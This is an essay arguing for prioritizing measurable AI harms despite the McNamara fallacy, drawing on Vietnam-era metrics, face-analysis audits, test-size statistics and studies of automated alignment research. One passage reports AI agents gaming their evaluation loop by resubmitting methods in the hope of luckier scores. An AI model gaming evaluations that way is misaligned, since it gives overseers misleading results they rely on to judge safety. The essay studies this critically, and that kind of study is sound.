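# The case for prioritizing measurable AI harms despite the McNamara fallacy

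## What the McNamara fallacy says and what a defence of measurement must answer

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) systems are much easier to measure than others. To test a program that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, for example, a tester can run it on photographs of people who have stated their gender and compare the error rates for darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and other groups. The work takes days, and a second tester using the same photographs will get much the same result. It is harder to measure how far a chatbot makes users dependent on it. Some users come to rely on a chatbot for company and advice until they struggle to decide anything without it or drift away from their friends. That harm builds over months, differs from one user to the next and has no sharp boundary with ordinary heavy use. Researchers can study it through interviews and long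 follow-up, but there is no quick way to test how much dependence a new chatbot will cause.

The error gap is a measurable harm, meaning one that a repeatable procedure can score today at an affordable cost. Dependence is a hard-to-measure harm, meaning one that no such procedure can score yet, often because the harm is diffuse, delayed, rare or contested. Suppose an evaluator has the money to study only one of the two well, and picks the error gap because studying it will produce a clear result. Critics warn that this choice may lead to the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure, then ignore what is hard to measure, then dismiss it, and finally deny it. Whether the evaluator has committed the fallacy depends on where in that sequence the fault begins.

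### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who ran a market research firm, coined the term in 1971, in a speech to marketing executives and then in the trade magazine *Sales Management*. He had in mind the numbers-led style of management that Robert McNamara had practised as president of the Ford Motor Company and then as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. In the passage from the magazine that Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces, Yankelovich described what happens when people apply that discipline too literally, and passed a verdict on each step:

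1. They measure whatever they can easily measure. This is "ok as far as it goes".
2. They disregard what they cannot measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is artificial and misleading.
3. They presume that what they cannot easily measure is not very important. This is blindness.
4. They say that what they cannot easily measure does not exist. This is suicide.

On this account, the evaluator who scores the error gap has done nothing wrong so far. The mistake comes if the evaluator, or the company that reads the results, then treats the chatbot's effect on its users as settled. A defender of measurement can therefore accept Yankelovich's whole argument and still put measurable harms first, provided that the institutions doing the measuring can stop at step one. Whether they can depends on how AI companies, auditors and regulators behave in practice, and Yankelovich was not hopeful.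 In the same article, quoted in Jono's newsletter *The McNamara Fallacy*, he called it a "short, fatal step" from admitting that some things will not go on a computer to forgetting about them.

Retellings often omit the approval of step one. Stimpunks' web page *McNamara Fallacy* quotes the four steps without it, and Jono counts prioritising the easier metrics as the first half of the fallacy. If that were right, an evaluator would commit the fallacy just by choosing those metrics, and no defence of the choice would be possible.

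Yankelovich's wording gives the stricter reading some support. Elsewhere in the article he defined the fallacy as responding to a complex problem full of intangibles by deciding to measure only the aspects that are easy to quantify, either because the rest are hard to measure or because they seem unimportant or even unreal. The evaluator fits the first half of that definition fairly well, since the study of dependence was passed over because it was difficult. The definition is not entirely consistent with the four steps. The best way to reconcile them is probably to read the definition as describing someone who has finished studying the problem and will now act on the easy aspects alone, whereas a person at step one is still collecting evidence. An evaluator on a tight budget is then a borderline case, who avoids the fallacy by stating plainly that nobody has studied the other harm and making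 sure that it still counts when someone decides whether to release the product.

People tend to forget that step two also includes giving an arbitrary number to something that can't easily be measured. An AI tester who feels uneasy about leaving dependence out of an overall safety score might be tempted to enter "2 out of 10" on a hunch. Yankelovich was right to put this in the same step as ignoring the problem. It would be more honest to leave the entry blank, because a reader of the overall score cannot tell the hunch from the measurements around it.

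The case behind the name predates the war's worst years. Jono recounts that Yankelovich had worked with Ford in McNamara's time and presented research on small cars. Some of it was qualitative and dealt with what the cars meant to their buyers. The rest was demographic and statistical, and less significant. As Ford assessed the research, it dropped the findings about meaning and kept only the figures. Ford already had the qualitative findings, so a lack of research funding cannot explain why it dropped them. Similarly, funding a good study of chatbot dependence would not by itself ensure that anyone used it.

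The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2015) offered an alternative rule, which is to measure what you can, take seriously what you can't, and manage both thoughtfully. This keeps the fallacy's first step, measuring what can be measured, and adds a safeguard against neglecting the rest. Few defenders of measurement would object, but the safeguard is hard to maintain because a number is included in every monthly report without anyone having to argue for it, while someone has to keep raising a concern that has no number.

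### McNamara's own defence

The Vietnam War made the fallacy famous. In the usual version, McNamara ran the war by statistics, above all the enemy body count, and the United States lost even though the numbers looked good. UnHerd's *How data wrecked American warfare* (2025) tells the story this way, as a warning against mistaking statistics for reality, and finds the same error in Donald Trump's tariff formula and in the cost-cutting of the government agency DOGE. In an often-repeated anecdote from 1962, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it and remarked that Lansdale could not measure it. If the story is true, it is an example of step two of the fallacy.

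To critics who said that he tried to quantify everything, McNamara replied that one obviously cannot quantify honour or beauty, "but things you can count, you ought to count." His method was to define a clear objective, make a plan to reach it, and monitor progress systematically so that he could change the plan if progress fell short. He describes it in "My Journey to Washington", the opening chapter of *In Retrospect*, his 1995 memoir with VanDeMark. *In Retrospect* explains that Vietnam had no front line to plot on a map, so his department looked for other variables: targets destroyed in the North, traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, prisoners, captured weapons and enemy dead. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost more men than it could replace, and the body count provided the estimate of losses needed to tell whether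 he had reached it.

This reply is a sound defence of step one. An army that has chosen to wear its enemy down should want to know how many of the enemy it is killing, just as a company that sells face-analysis software should want to know whom it misclassifies. But the reply does not defend the later steps, and it uses convenient examples, honour and beauty, which would not have changed any decision about troop numbers. It omits the loyalty of villagers, which might have changed many of those decisions.

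McNamara also conceded that the reports were often misleading. In his account, Westmoreland concluded in the spring of 1967 that the crossover point had arrived, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported in May that the communists were still expanding their main forces. The CIA was right. McNamara added that the enemy largely controlled its own casualties, because it chose where, when and for how long to fight. A high count could therefore mean that the Americans were winning, or that the enemy had decided to stand and fight that month.

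### What the army measured, and what it failed to ask

In *No Sure Victory*, a history of how the US Army judged its progress in Vietnam, Daddis (2009) rejects the claim that the army relied on body counts alone. Daddis, an army officer, contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where commanders could measure their progress by the ground they took. Holding ground in Vietnam showed little about progress, so the American headquarters tracked many other things. Its monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered force ratios, enemy incidents, air sorties, weapons losses, the security of roads and bases, control of population and territory, and the defences of hamlets. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, an essay that draws on Daddis, counts more than 180 metrics in total. According to History News Network's *Judging What's Vital*, a single system for rating the government's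 control of the countryside produced 90,000 pages a month, and the army as a whole produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day. Later in the war the army even gathered data on what peasants thought, which was roughly what Lansdale had asked for.

Daddis argues that the army measured everything and, "in a real sense, measured nothing," because it thought poorly about the numbers. Few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, and fewer still knew much about Vietnamese society. The command never agreed on its strategy. It pursued search-and-destroy missions, clearing operations and local security at once without saying which mattered most, so it had no clear goal against which to measure progress. A body count made some sense in a fight with North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but a commander could learn almost nothing from it about whether insurgents were losing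 control of a village in the Mekong Delta. Staff officers seldom tied a metric to an objective and few people looked for trends, so collecting data became an end in itself.

Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows that a military operation can produce good figures without achieving a good result. Twenty-one American and South Vietnamese battalions took part, and the Americans reported 1,016 casualties in the enemy division they were hunting. Their general was very satisfied. But the enemy stopped fighting, withdrew towards Cambodia, and came back once the American units had left. Its political hold on the province's villages was still intact.

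Others who knew the figures drew a conclusion more favourable to measurement. Time's *Too Little McNamara?* reviewed a book by two of McNamara's former analysts, Enthoven and Smith, who complained that nobody had insisted on trying systematically to understand the war. Their office's pilot studies had shown that the enemy had enough men to fight on for years, even taking the inflated body counts at face value. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but if they were right, the war's most notorious figures were enough to refute the strategy behind them, and the remedy was a few weeks of arithmetic that senior people were willing to read.

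Askonas is less optimistic. He thinks the count at headquarters was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, and that the larger mistake was underestimating how many deaths the North would accept. In his view, the count did the most damage in the field, where the officers who reported it were also judged by it. He concludes that metrics have limits that choosing better ones will not remove, and that progress on many indicators does not add up to a strategy.

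Enthoven's complaint and Askonas's can both be true. Together, they make the Vietnam War weak evidence against counting itself, but much better evidence against collecting counts before deciding how to use them. An AI company that runs two hundred safety tests on every model without agreeing on what result would delay a release resembles Westmoreland's headquarters more than a company with one crude score and a firm rule for acting on it does.

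Most army officers in Vietnam knew that will, morale and political strength mattered, according to History News Network. But they were under pressure from above to report progress, and they reported what they could quantify. This should still worry anyone who wants to stop at step one, because the officers left the intangibles out of their reports despite knowing they were important.

### Where to look and what to conclude

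Critics of measurement often mention the McNamara fallacy together with the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look rather than where the object is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The policeman asks whether he dropped them there, and the man replies that he lost them in the park but is searching where the light is.

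The drunk's mistake, if it is one, is about where to look, while the McNamara fallacy is about what to conclude afterwards. The drunk knows his keys are in the park, and he never says they are unimportant. He would commit the McNamara fallacy if he searched under the streetlight, found nothing and concluded that he had never owned any keys.

Either error can occur without the other. Ford's researchers searched in the right place, beyond what was easy to measure, and learned what small cars meant to people, but the company dropped the finding anyway. In the opposite case, an AI evaluator may spend the entire budget on error gaps while suspecting that the chatbot does more damage, and say so on the first page of the results. That evaluator may be looking in the wrong place but has drawn no false conclusion. Searching where measurement is easy can even be sensible, if it takes few enough resources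 and has some chance of finding what the evaluator is looking for.

These two mistakes need different remedies. Someone who has searched in the wrong place needs to move some of the budget, while someone who has drawn the wrong conclusion may need no more research, only a more careful statement of what the existing research covers. Critics who treat the two mistakes as one tend to demand new studies when a sentence disclosing the research's limits would be enough, or to accept a disclosure when the budget needs to change.

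### The vocabulary of measurement

Social scientists call the thing they want to know about a construct, to distinguish it from any score for it. Fairness is the construct behind tests of face-analysis software, and dependence is the one behind worries about chatbots. Nobody can measure a construct directly, so testers use a proxy, which is a measured quantity that stands in for it. The gap in error rates between two groups is a proxy for unfairness, and hours of use per day could be a proxy for dependence.

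Validity is how far a score supports the conclusions that people draw from it. Hours of use would have poor validity as a sign of dependence, since a translator who keeps a chatbot open all day for work would score high, and a lonely teenager who consults it for ten minutes before every decision would score low. Validity depends on the conclusion as well as the score. The error gap on a set of passport-style photographs supports a claim about such photographs quite well, but it supports a claim about street cameras at night much less well, and it cannot show whether anyone should be guessing gender from faces at all.

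Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Chatbots usually produce their replies with some randomness, so a tester who sends the same hundred dangerous requests on two days may get four harmful replies on Monday and nine on Tuesday. If nobody has changed the system, the difference reflects the test's unreliability, and a company would be wrong to treat a fall from nine to four as an improvement. Sending each request many times makes the result more reliable. A reliable score can still be invalid, as with the translator's hours of use, which will come out the same every week.

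A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, applied in the same way to many systems. A list of dangerous requests becomes a benchmark when the tester fixes its contents, writes down what counts as a harmful reply, and puts every company's chatbot through the same procedure. Fixing the items removes one source of disagreement between testers, but it doesn't show that they chose the right items.

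### The defence and the charges against it

The case for putting measurable harms first rests on three claims. The first is that developers can reduce a measurable harm faster than one that shows up years later in interviews, because they can recompute a score after every change to a system and quickly learn which changes help. The second is that a benchmark lets buyers, regulators and journalists see which of several systems does worse without relying on any company's word. The third and most ambitious is that some measurable harms may rise and fall together with hard-to-measure ones. If chatbots that flatter people in a ten-minute test also turn out to be the ones that people come to depend on, the test would help predict dependence as well as measure flattery.

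Critics reply that scored harms draw staff and money away from unscored ones, even when nobody has decided that the unscored ones matter less. This is known as displacement. They also invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for changing it. They doubt the correlations, which may be weak or may not hold for a new kind of system. They question coverage, the share of relevant harms that a set of evaluations examines, because a product can score best on every evaluation and still cause harms that none of them examines. Finally, they suspect that readers of a safety report will assume a harm is absent because the report gives no number for it. Those readers would be taking Yankelovich's third step on the way to his fourth, even if the evaluator who wrote the report took neither.

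## How a score makes a harm easier to reduce

The first claim in the defence is that developers can reduce a measurable harm faster because they can test whether each change helps. They run the current system on a set of test items and record how often it does the harmful thing, which gives them a baseline. They then change something, such as the training data or the system's standing instructions, and run the same items again. If the harm rate has fallen and nothing else has got worse, they keep the change and use the new rate as the baseline for the next attempt. Otherwise they go back to the old version and try another idea.

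A score helps a developer accumulate small gains. Ten changes that each remove a tenth of the remaining harm will together cut the original harm by about 65 percent, provided that the developer can tell those ten from the changes that did nothing.

A company that worries about dependence has no such routine. Suppose it instructs its chatbot to suggest that users call a friend once they have chatted for an hour. A few users thank the company, and others complain about the nagging. The team that proposed the change believes it works, but nobody can check, so the company keeps or drops it according to who argues best. If a new memory feature undoes any benefit six months later, nobody will notice.

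### How many tests the loop needs

Even with a score, luck can hide a real improvement. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 4 percent of dangerous requests, and a change lowers the true rate to 3 percent. A developer who tries 100 of these requests on each version should expect four harmful replies from the old version and three from the new. But about four times in ten, the new version will score the same or worse, and the developer will discard a change that helped.

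Statisticians have a standard formula for how many items are enough, and it needs two conventions. At 5 percent significance, the developer accepts a one-in-twenty chance of seeing a difference between versions that are in fact equally harmful. At 80 percent power, the developer has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, the number of items for each version is roughly:

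n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. For rates of 4 and 3 percent, the expression in square brackets is 0.0675 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the developer needs about 5,300 items per version. A test of that size is manageable, especially if another AI model grades the replies.

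Now suppose that the failure occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000, and that a change halves it to 1 in 200,000. This is a much bigger proportional improvement, but the formula gives about 4.7 million items per version. When a change halves a rare harm, the number of items needed is about 47 divided by the starting rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs a test ten times as large. The test has to grow because a developer learns from the failures that turn up, and a system that seldom fails produces few of them. The 47 is also the number of failures to expect from the worse version, compared with about 24 from the better one.

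If each item costs one cent to run and grade, a single comparison costs about $106 for the common harm and about $94,000 for the rare one. At those prices, a developer can try hundreds of ideas for reducing the common harm but probably only a handful for the rare one.

Rare failures can still do a lot of damage. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day and fails in 1 out of 100,000 fails a thousand times a day. Developers can use a smaller test if they write items that provoke the failure more often, but the results then don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. So rarity alone can make a harm hard to measure, even when everyone agrees on what counts as one. The argument from feedback favours harms that are both frequent and easy to recognise, which are not always the worst ones.

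### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The strongest historical evidence for the loop comes from software that guesses gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The standard test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by gender and skin type.

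Overall, the products misclassified roughly 6 to 12 percent of the faces. Buolamwini and Gebru split the results by group and found that all three products misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between 21 and 35 percent of darker-skinned women. A customer who had seen only the overall accuracy would not have known about this gap.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results, and all three companies released new versions of their products within seven months of the audit. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the products again in August 2018, and also through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

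| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Chance cannot explain the improvement. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's errors on them fell from about 56 to about 4. Under the formula, fewer than 40 women would be enough to detect a difference that large. Because the harm was so frequent, a small, carefully built test was enough to expose it and then confirm the repair.

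The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the named companies improved because of the audit, not because the whole industry was improving at the same pace. But it was not a controlled experiment. Amazon's and Kairos's products were not tested the first time, so their error rates could also have been falling from a higher starting point. The audit also brought bad publicity, and the results cannot separate the effect of having a score from the effect of embarrassment. And a company could improve on formal portraits of politicians without improving as much on other photographs. Still, the errors fell quickly and by a lot, and without the breakdown by group, it is hard to see how the companies would have known what to fix or how Raji and Buolamwini would have known that they had fixed it.

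### What the smaller gap left alone

One of Amazon's objections to the follow-up audit was that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is. That is correct, so progress on the first task doesn't guarantee progress on the second. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, 2019), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested 189 face recognition algorithms for false matches, in which an algorithm takes two different people for the same person. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. The rates were generally high for people from East Asia and West and East Africa. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large gallery showed no detectable gap between groups, so developers could evidently close this gap too,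 but they needed a separate score to find it.

A lower error rate does less to change how police use the software. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over the theft of watches from a shop. The software had matched a poor still from a security camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams, and detectives then showed the photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had not seen the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Better software might have returned a different name, but retraining a model could not have changed the rules on what police may do with a match. The city's 2024 settlement with Williams changed those rules, and police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

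*Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Garvie, 2019) describes a case in which the algorithm's accuracy hardly mattered. New York detectives had a picture of a suspected beer thief that was too blurred to produce a match. One of them thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested one of the people the search returned. Removing the algorithm's error gap would not have fixed the search, because it would still have returned people who resembled Harrelson.

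The score also could not determine whether the product should exist. Microsoft had the lowest error rate of the five companies in 2018, but in 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the gender-guessing feature, along with features that inferred age and emotion.

This shows the limits of the loop of measuring, fixing and retesting, but it is not a reason to avoid measuring the gap. Microsoft's engineers could reduce the errors because they controlled the training data and could rerun the test. What a detective does with a result was outside their control, and the benchmark did not measure it.

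### When AI agents run the loop

People took months to run the loop in the face-analysis case, but AI agents can now run it by themselves for some harms. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what its developers or users want. These included deception, social bias, privacy violations, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

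Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the existing research and the results so far, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing its result, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues scored a method by the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half of its gap. They combined three to five benchmarks for each failure by taking the geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method makes no progress on even one of them, so an agent could not get a high score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. They also rejected any method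 that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains largely carried over to simulated conversations with an adversarial user and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could raise the score with only one benchmark to work on, but they needed several for the improvement to generalise.

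For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score and could not revise them, so this was not a fair contest between machines and people. The agents' figure also overstates how good the method is, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison does show the value of feedback, though. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's other abilities intact. The people who proposed these ideas had published on the failure they were trying to fix, yet only the test revealed that the ideas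 did not work. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from a starting point the agents chose. The two sets reached similar results, so the starting point hardly mattered once the loop was running.

The agents sometimes abused the loop. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting can raise a score by chance, as the sample-size arithmetic predicts. A developer who tests a hundred useless changes at 5 percent significance should expect about five apparent differences, around half of which will look like improvements. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

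In an earlier project, AI agents progressed just as quickly on a single scored problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that the agents recovered, where 1.0 means matching a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

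It is less certain that this works on the models companies sell. Chen and colleagues had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to 65 percent on their measure of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples, but the production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. They also did not test whether the gains last through heavy further training on other tasks. The paper's title, which is limited to well-characterized failures, fits the evidence better than the broader title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

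### Judging research that has no score

Much safety research has no number to improve. Someone has to decide which risks deserve study and whether a proposed experiment would reveal anything about them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can make these judgements. They had a model write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. They then built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better. The model being tested must pick the one the researcher preferred.

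The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly between two proposals 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It reached that score only at the highest reasoning setting and got 48 percent at a low setting. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would get 77 percent. The lowest-scoring model got about 41 percent, and nearly all the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of the proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

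With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the ranking of models is unreliable. By the formula above, distinguishing a model that is right 60 percent of the time from one that is right half the time would take about 385 pairs per model. Even so, no model came close to the 77 percent estimated for researchers.

The human figure also needs caution. Before the researchers discussed the proposals with one another, they agreed on which of two was better only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion and after all but the most confident judgements were dropped. The 77 percent covers only pairs that were further selected for a wide difference in rating. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led to good research, so if a model disagreed with the researchers and was right, TASTE would mark it wrong. The 53 percent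 is perhaps the study's most useful number for understanding what developers lose when they have no score, because experienced people relying on their individual judgement barely agreed on which idea to try.

A benchmark with a similar name, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), sharpens the contrast. It gave models eight research problems, each with a fixed goal and a score, and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to reach the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' score with less than half as much computing for its experiments and at about a thirtieth of the cost, although the uncertainty around that advantage is wide. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of having a score. Their results still fit the pattern seen with the automated researchers, in which models do well when an experiment returns a number and poorly when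 they have to judge which problem is worth working on.

Developers may be able to hand the second kind of work to AI agents anyway, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is risky. Even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, their research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. The developers would then release a system they wrongly believed to be safe. An agent working on a jailbreak benchmark can make mistakes too, but a bad method will usually get a bad score.

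### Should people still work on scored harms?

These results suggest that scoring a harm has become more valuable. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours on one idea. If a benchmark lets a developer greatly reduce a harm for roughly the price of one person's working day, then more harms should have benchmarks. Without one, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against", as Chen and colleagues put it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) draws the same conclusion and calls on the safety community to build many more benchmarks, partly because AI companies already have plenty for speeding up their work on capabilities.

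The second conclusion is that harms which already have good scores need fewer people. If agents can reduce sycophancy over a weekend, a researcher who spends a year looking for training methods against it should probably be working on something else. frmsaul also argues that handing over the tasks that already have a numerical score would free people to work out what could go wrong, design new measures and interpret surprising results. Wen and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck because there are more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, experts should spend less of their time on harms that are easy to score.

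Both conclusions are right, because they concern different uses of resources. The agents' success strengthens the case for funding scores but weakens the case for keeping experts at work on harms that already have scores. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to cite it as a reason for staff to spend another year refining fixes for jailbreaks.

This work still needs people, however. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were variations on one approach that human researchers had already published. The agents were refining research that took people years to produce, and no such research will exist for a newly discovered harm. People also have to choose and check the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues expect to need new ones as models outgrow the old. They warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, which would make each round slow and expensive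 again.

More fundamentally, all ten failures were things a model does and a developer can train it to stop doing. Some harms depend on what people do with a system, as in Detroit, and retraining the model will at best reduce them. An AI company that moved its experts off the scored failures would have good reason to assign some of them to these harms, but nothing in the loop makes it do so, and it could just as easily cut their jobs.

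## How common tests let outsiders compare systems

A developer can make its product safer using private tests that it designs itself, but people outside the company need more than that to compare products. Suppose a school is choosing between two chatbots for its pupils. One company reports that its chatbot refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, and the other reports 96 percent. The school can't tell which chatbot is safer, because the second company may have used harder requests. The second argument for measurement is that a common test solves this problem. If someone who works for neither company gives both chatbots the same test, the school gets a comparison that neither company controls.

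### What makes a comparison reproducible

A comparison is reproducible if a second tester, working only from the published description, gets about the same result. The description has to specify the test items, the rule for scoring each reply and the model's settings. The tester should also report how much of the result could be due to chance. If any of these is missing, the safer system can appear less safe.

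Using the same items stops a company from picking easy ones and makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose one chatbot gives harmful replies to 40 of 1,000 requests and another to 30. If each received a different set of requests, two equally harmful chatbots would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. If both received the same 1,000 requests, the testers can compare individual failures. Perhaps both chatbots failed on 28 requests, the first alone failed on 12 others, and the second alone failed on 2. The 28 shared failures don't help to tell the chatbots apart, but if the two were equally harmful, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

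The scoring rule matters because many replies are neither clear refusals nor clear help. If 20 replies out of 1,000 give full instructions for making a poison and another 60 decline but name the ingredients, a tester who counts only full instructions will report a harm rate of 2 percent, while one who counts both will report 8 percent. When another AI model does the grading, its version and instructions are also part of the rule. If the tester switches to a more lenient grader without saying so, chatbots will seem to have become safer even if their replies haven't changed.

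Settings include the version of the model, its standing instructions, how long it may reason and how many attempts the tester makes. For example, a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Fable 5's score on TASTE. The number of attempts can matter even more. If a chatbot has a 4 percent chance of replying harmfully on each attempt, a tester who sends every request ten times and counts it as a failure if any reply is harmful will record a failure rate of about 34 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a league table that lists one company's 4 percent next to a rival's 34 percent would not show which chatbot is safer.

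Without a margin of error, readers may mistake chance differences between systems for real ones. If a system fails four of 100 requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percent, so a newspaper shouldn't call a rival that fails seven nearly twice as bad.

Publishing the materials prevents many of these problems. *PhysicsBench* (2026), which introduces a leaderboard for AI models used in engineering, warns that results are often impossible to reproduce without the code, data and configuration behind them. Its leaderboard can be rebuilt from stored results for each model.

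A fixed test also becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach its maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, separated models well for several years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on it and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting scores. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. When models near that limit, testers have to write a new exam, whose scores will not be comparable with the old ones.

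### Numbers that opponents can contest

When other people can reproduce a result, they can also dispute it. Bueno de Mesquita (2013), in *The Aims of Public Policy Address*, gave a general version of this argument to new public policy students at the University of Chicago. The talk was about the perils of quantification, but Bueno de Mesquita began by calling quantification essential. Quantifying something forces people to define what they mean and to face trade-offs, because they have to compare costs and benefits. It also creates "a framework of contestability", in which both sides know what the claim is and what evidence would count against it. Bueno de Mesquita considers these features critical for democratic accountability.

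AI companies often make claims that outsiders can't check. If a company says it takes child safety seriously, a critic can only disagree. But if it reports that its chatbot gave sexual content to an account registered to a 13-year-old in 0.2 percent of 5,000 tests, the critic can rerun the tests, object to the definition of sexual content, or ask what happened in the ten failures. The company can also use test results to answer an unfair accusation, which is hard to do when the accusation is that people don't trust it.

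Bueno de Mesquita's example is a World Bank memo from the early 1990s by the economist Larry Summers. Summers measured the cost of pollution by the earnings people lose when it makes them ill or kills them. That cost is lowest where wages are lowest, so Summers called the logic of dumping toxic waste in the poorest countries "impeccable". Most readers find this conclusion repugnant. But because Summers set out his steps, Bueno de Mesquita can accept the arithmetic and identify the non-economic step, the assumption that a policy is good if it raises total material welfare. A vaguer memo could have led to the same policy and been harder to criticize.

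In another story from the address, a researcher had found that moving children from abusive homes into foster care benefited them by more than it cost. An audience member objected that the calculation left out how much the abusive parents would pay to keep their children. The researcher conceded the point instead of replying that children have a right not to be abused. The number was open to challenge, but the challenge made the discussion worse because people argued about what to include in the calculation without asking whether a calculation should settle the matter. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this happens often, and that analysts have become utilitarians because they quantify.

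The accountability argument is therefore strongest when people already agree on what they want to know. A benchmark is useful to a company and its critics when they argue about how often a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. It is much less useful to a parent who thinks children should not have chatbots as friends, because that objection doesn't depend on how often harm occurs.

### Simple rules and expert judgment

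Outsiders could also ask experts to try each system and give an overall opinion. Psychologists have compared such judgments with simple scoring rules since the 1950s, and the rules have done surprisingly well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted things like success in training or the outcome of treatment. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

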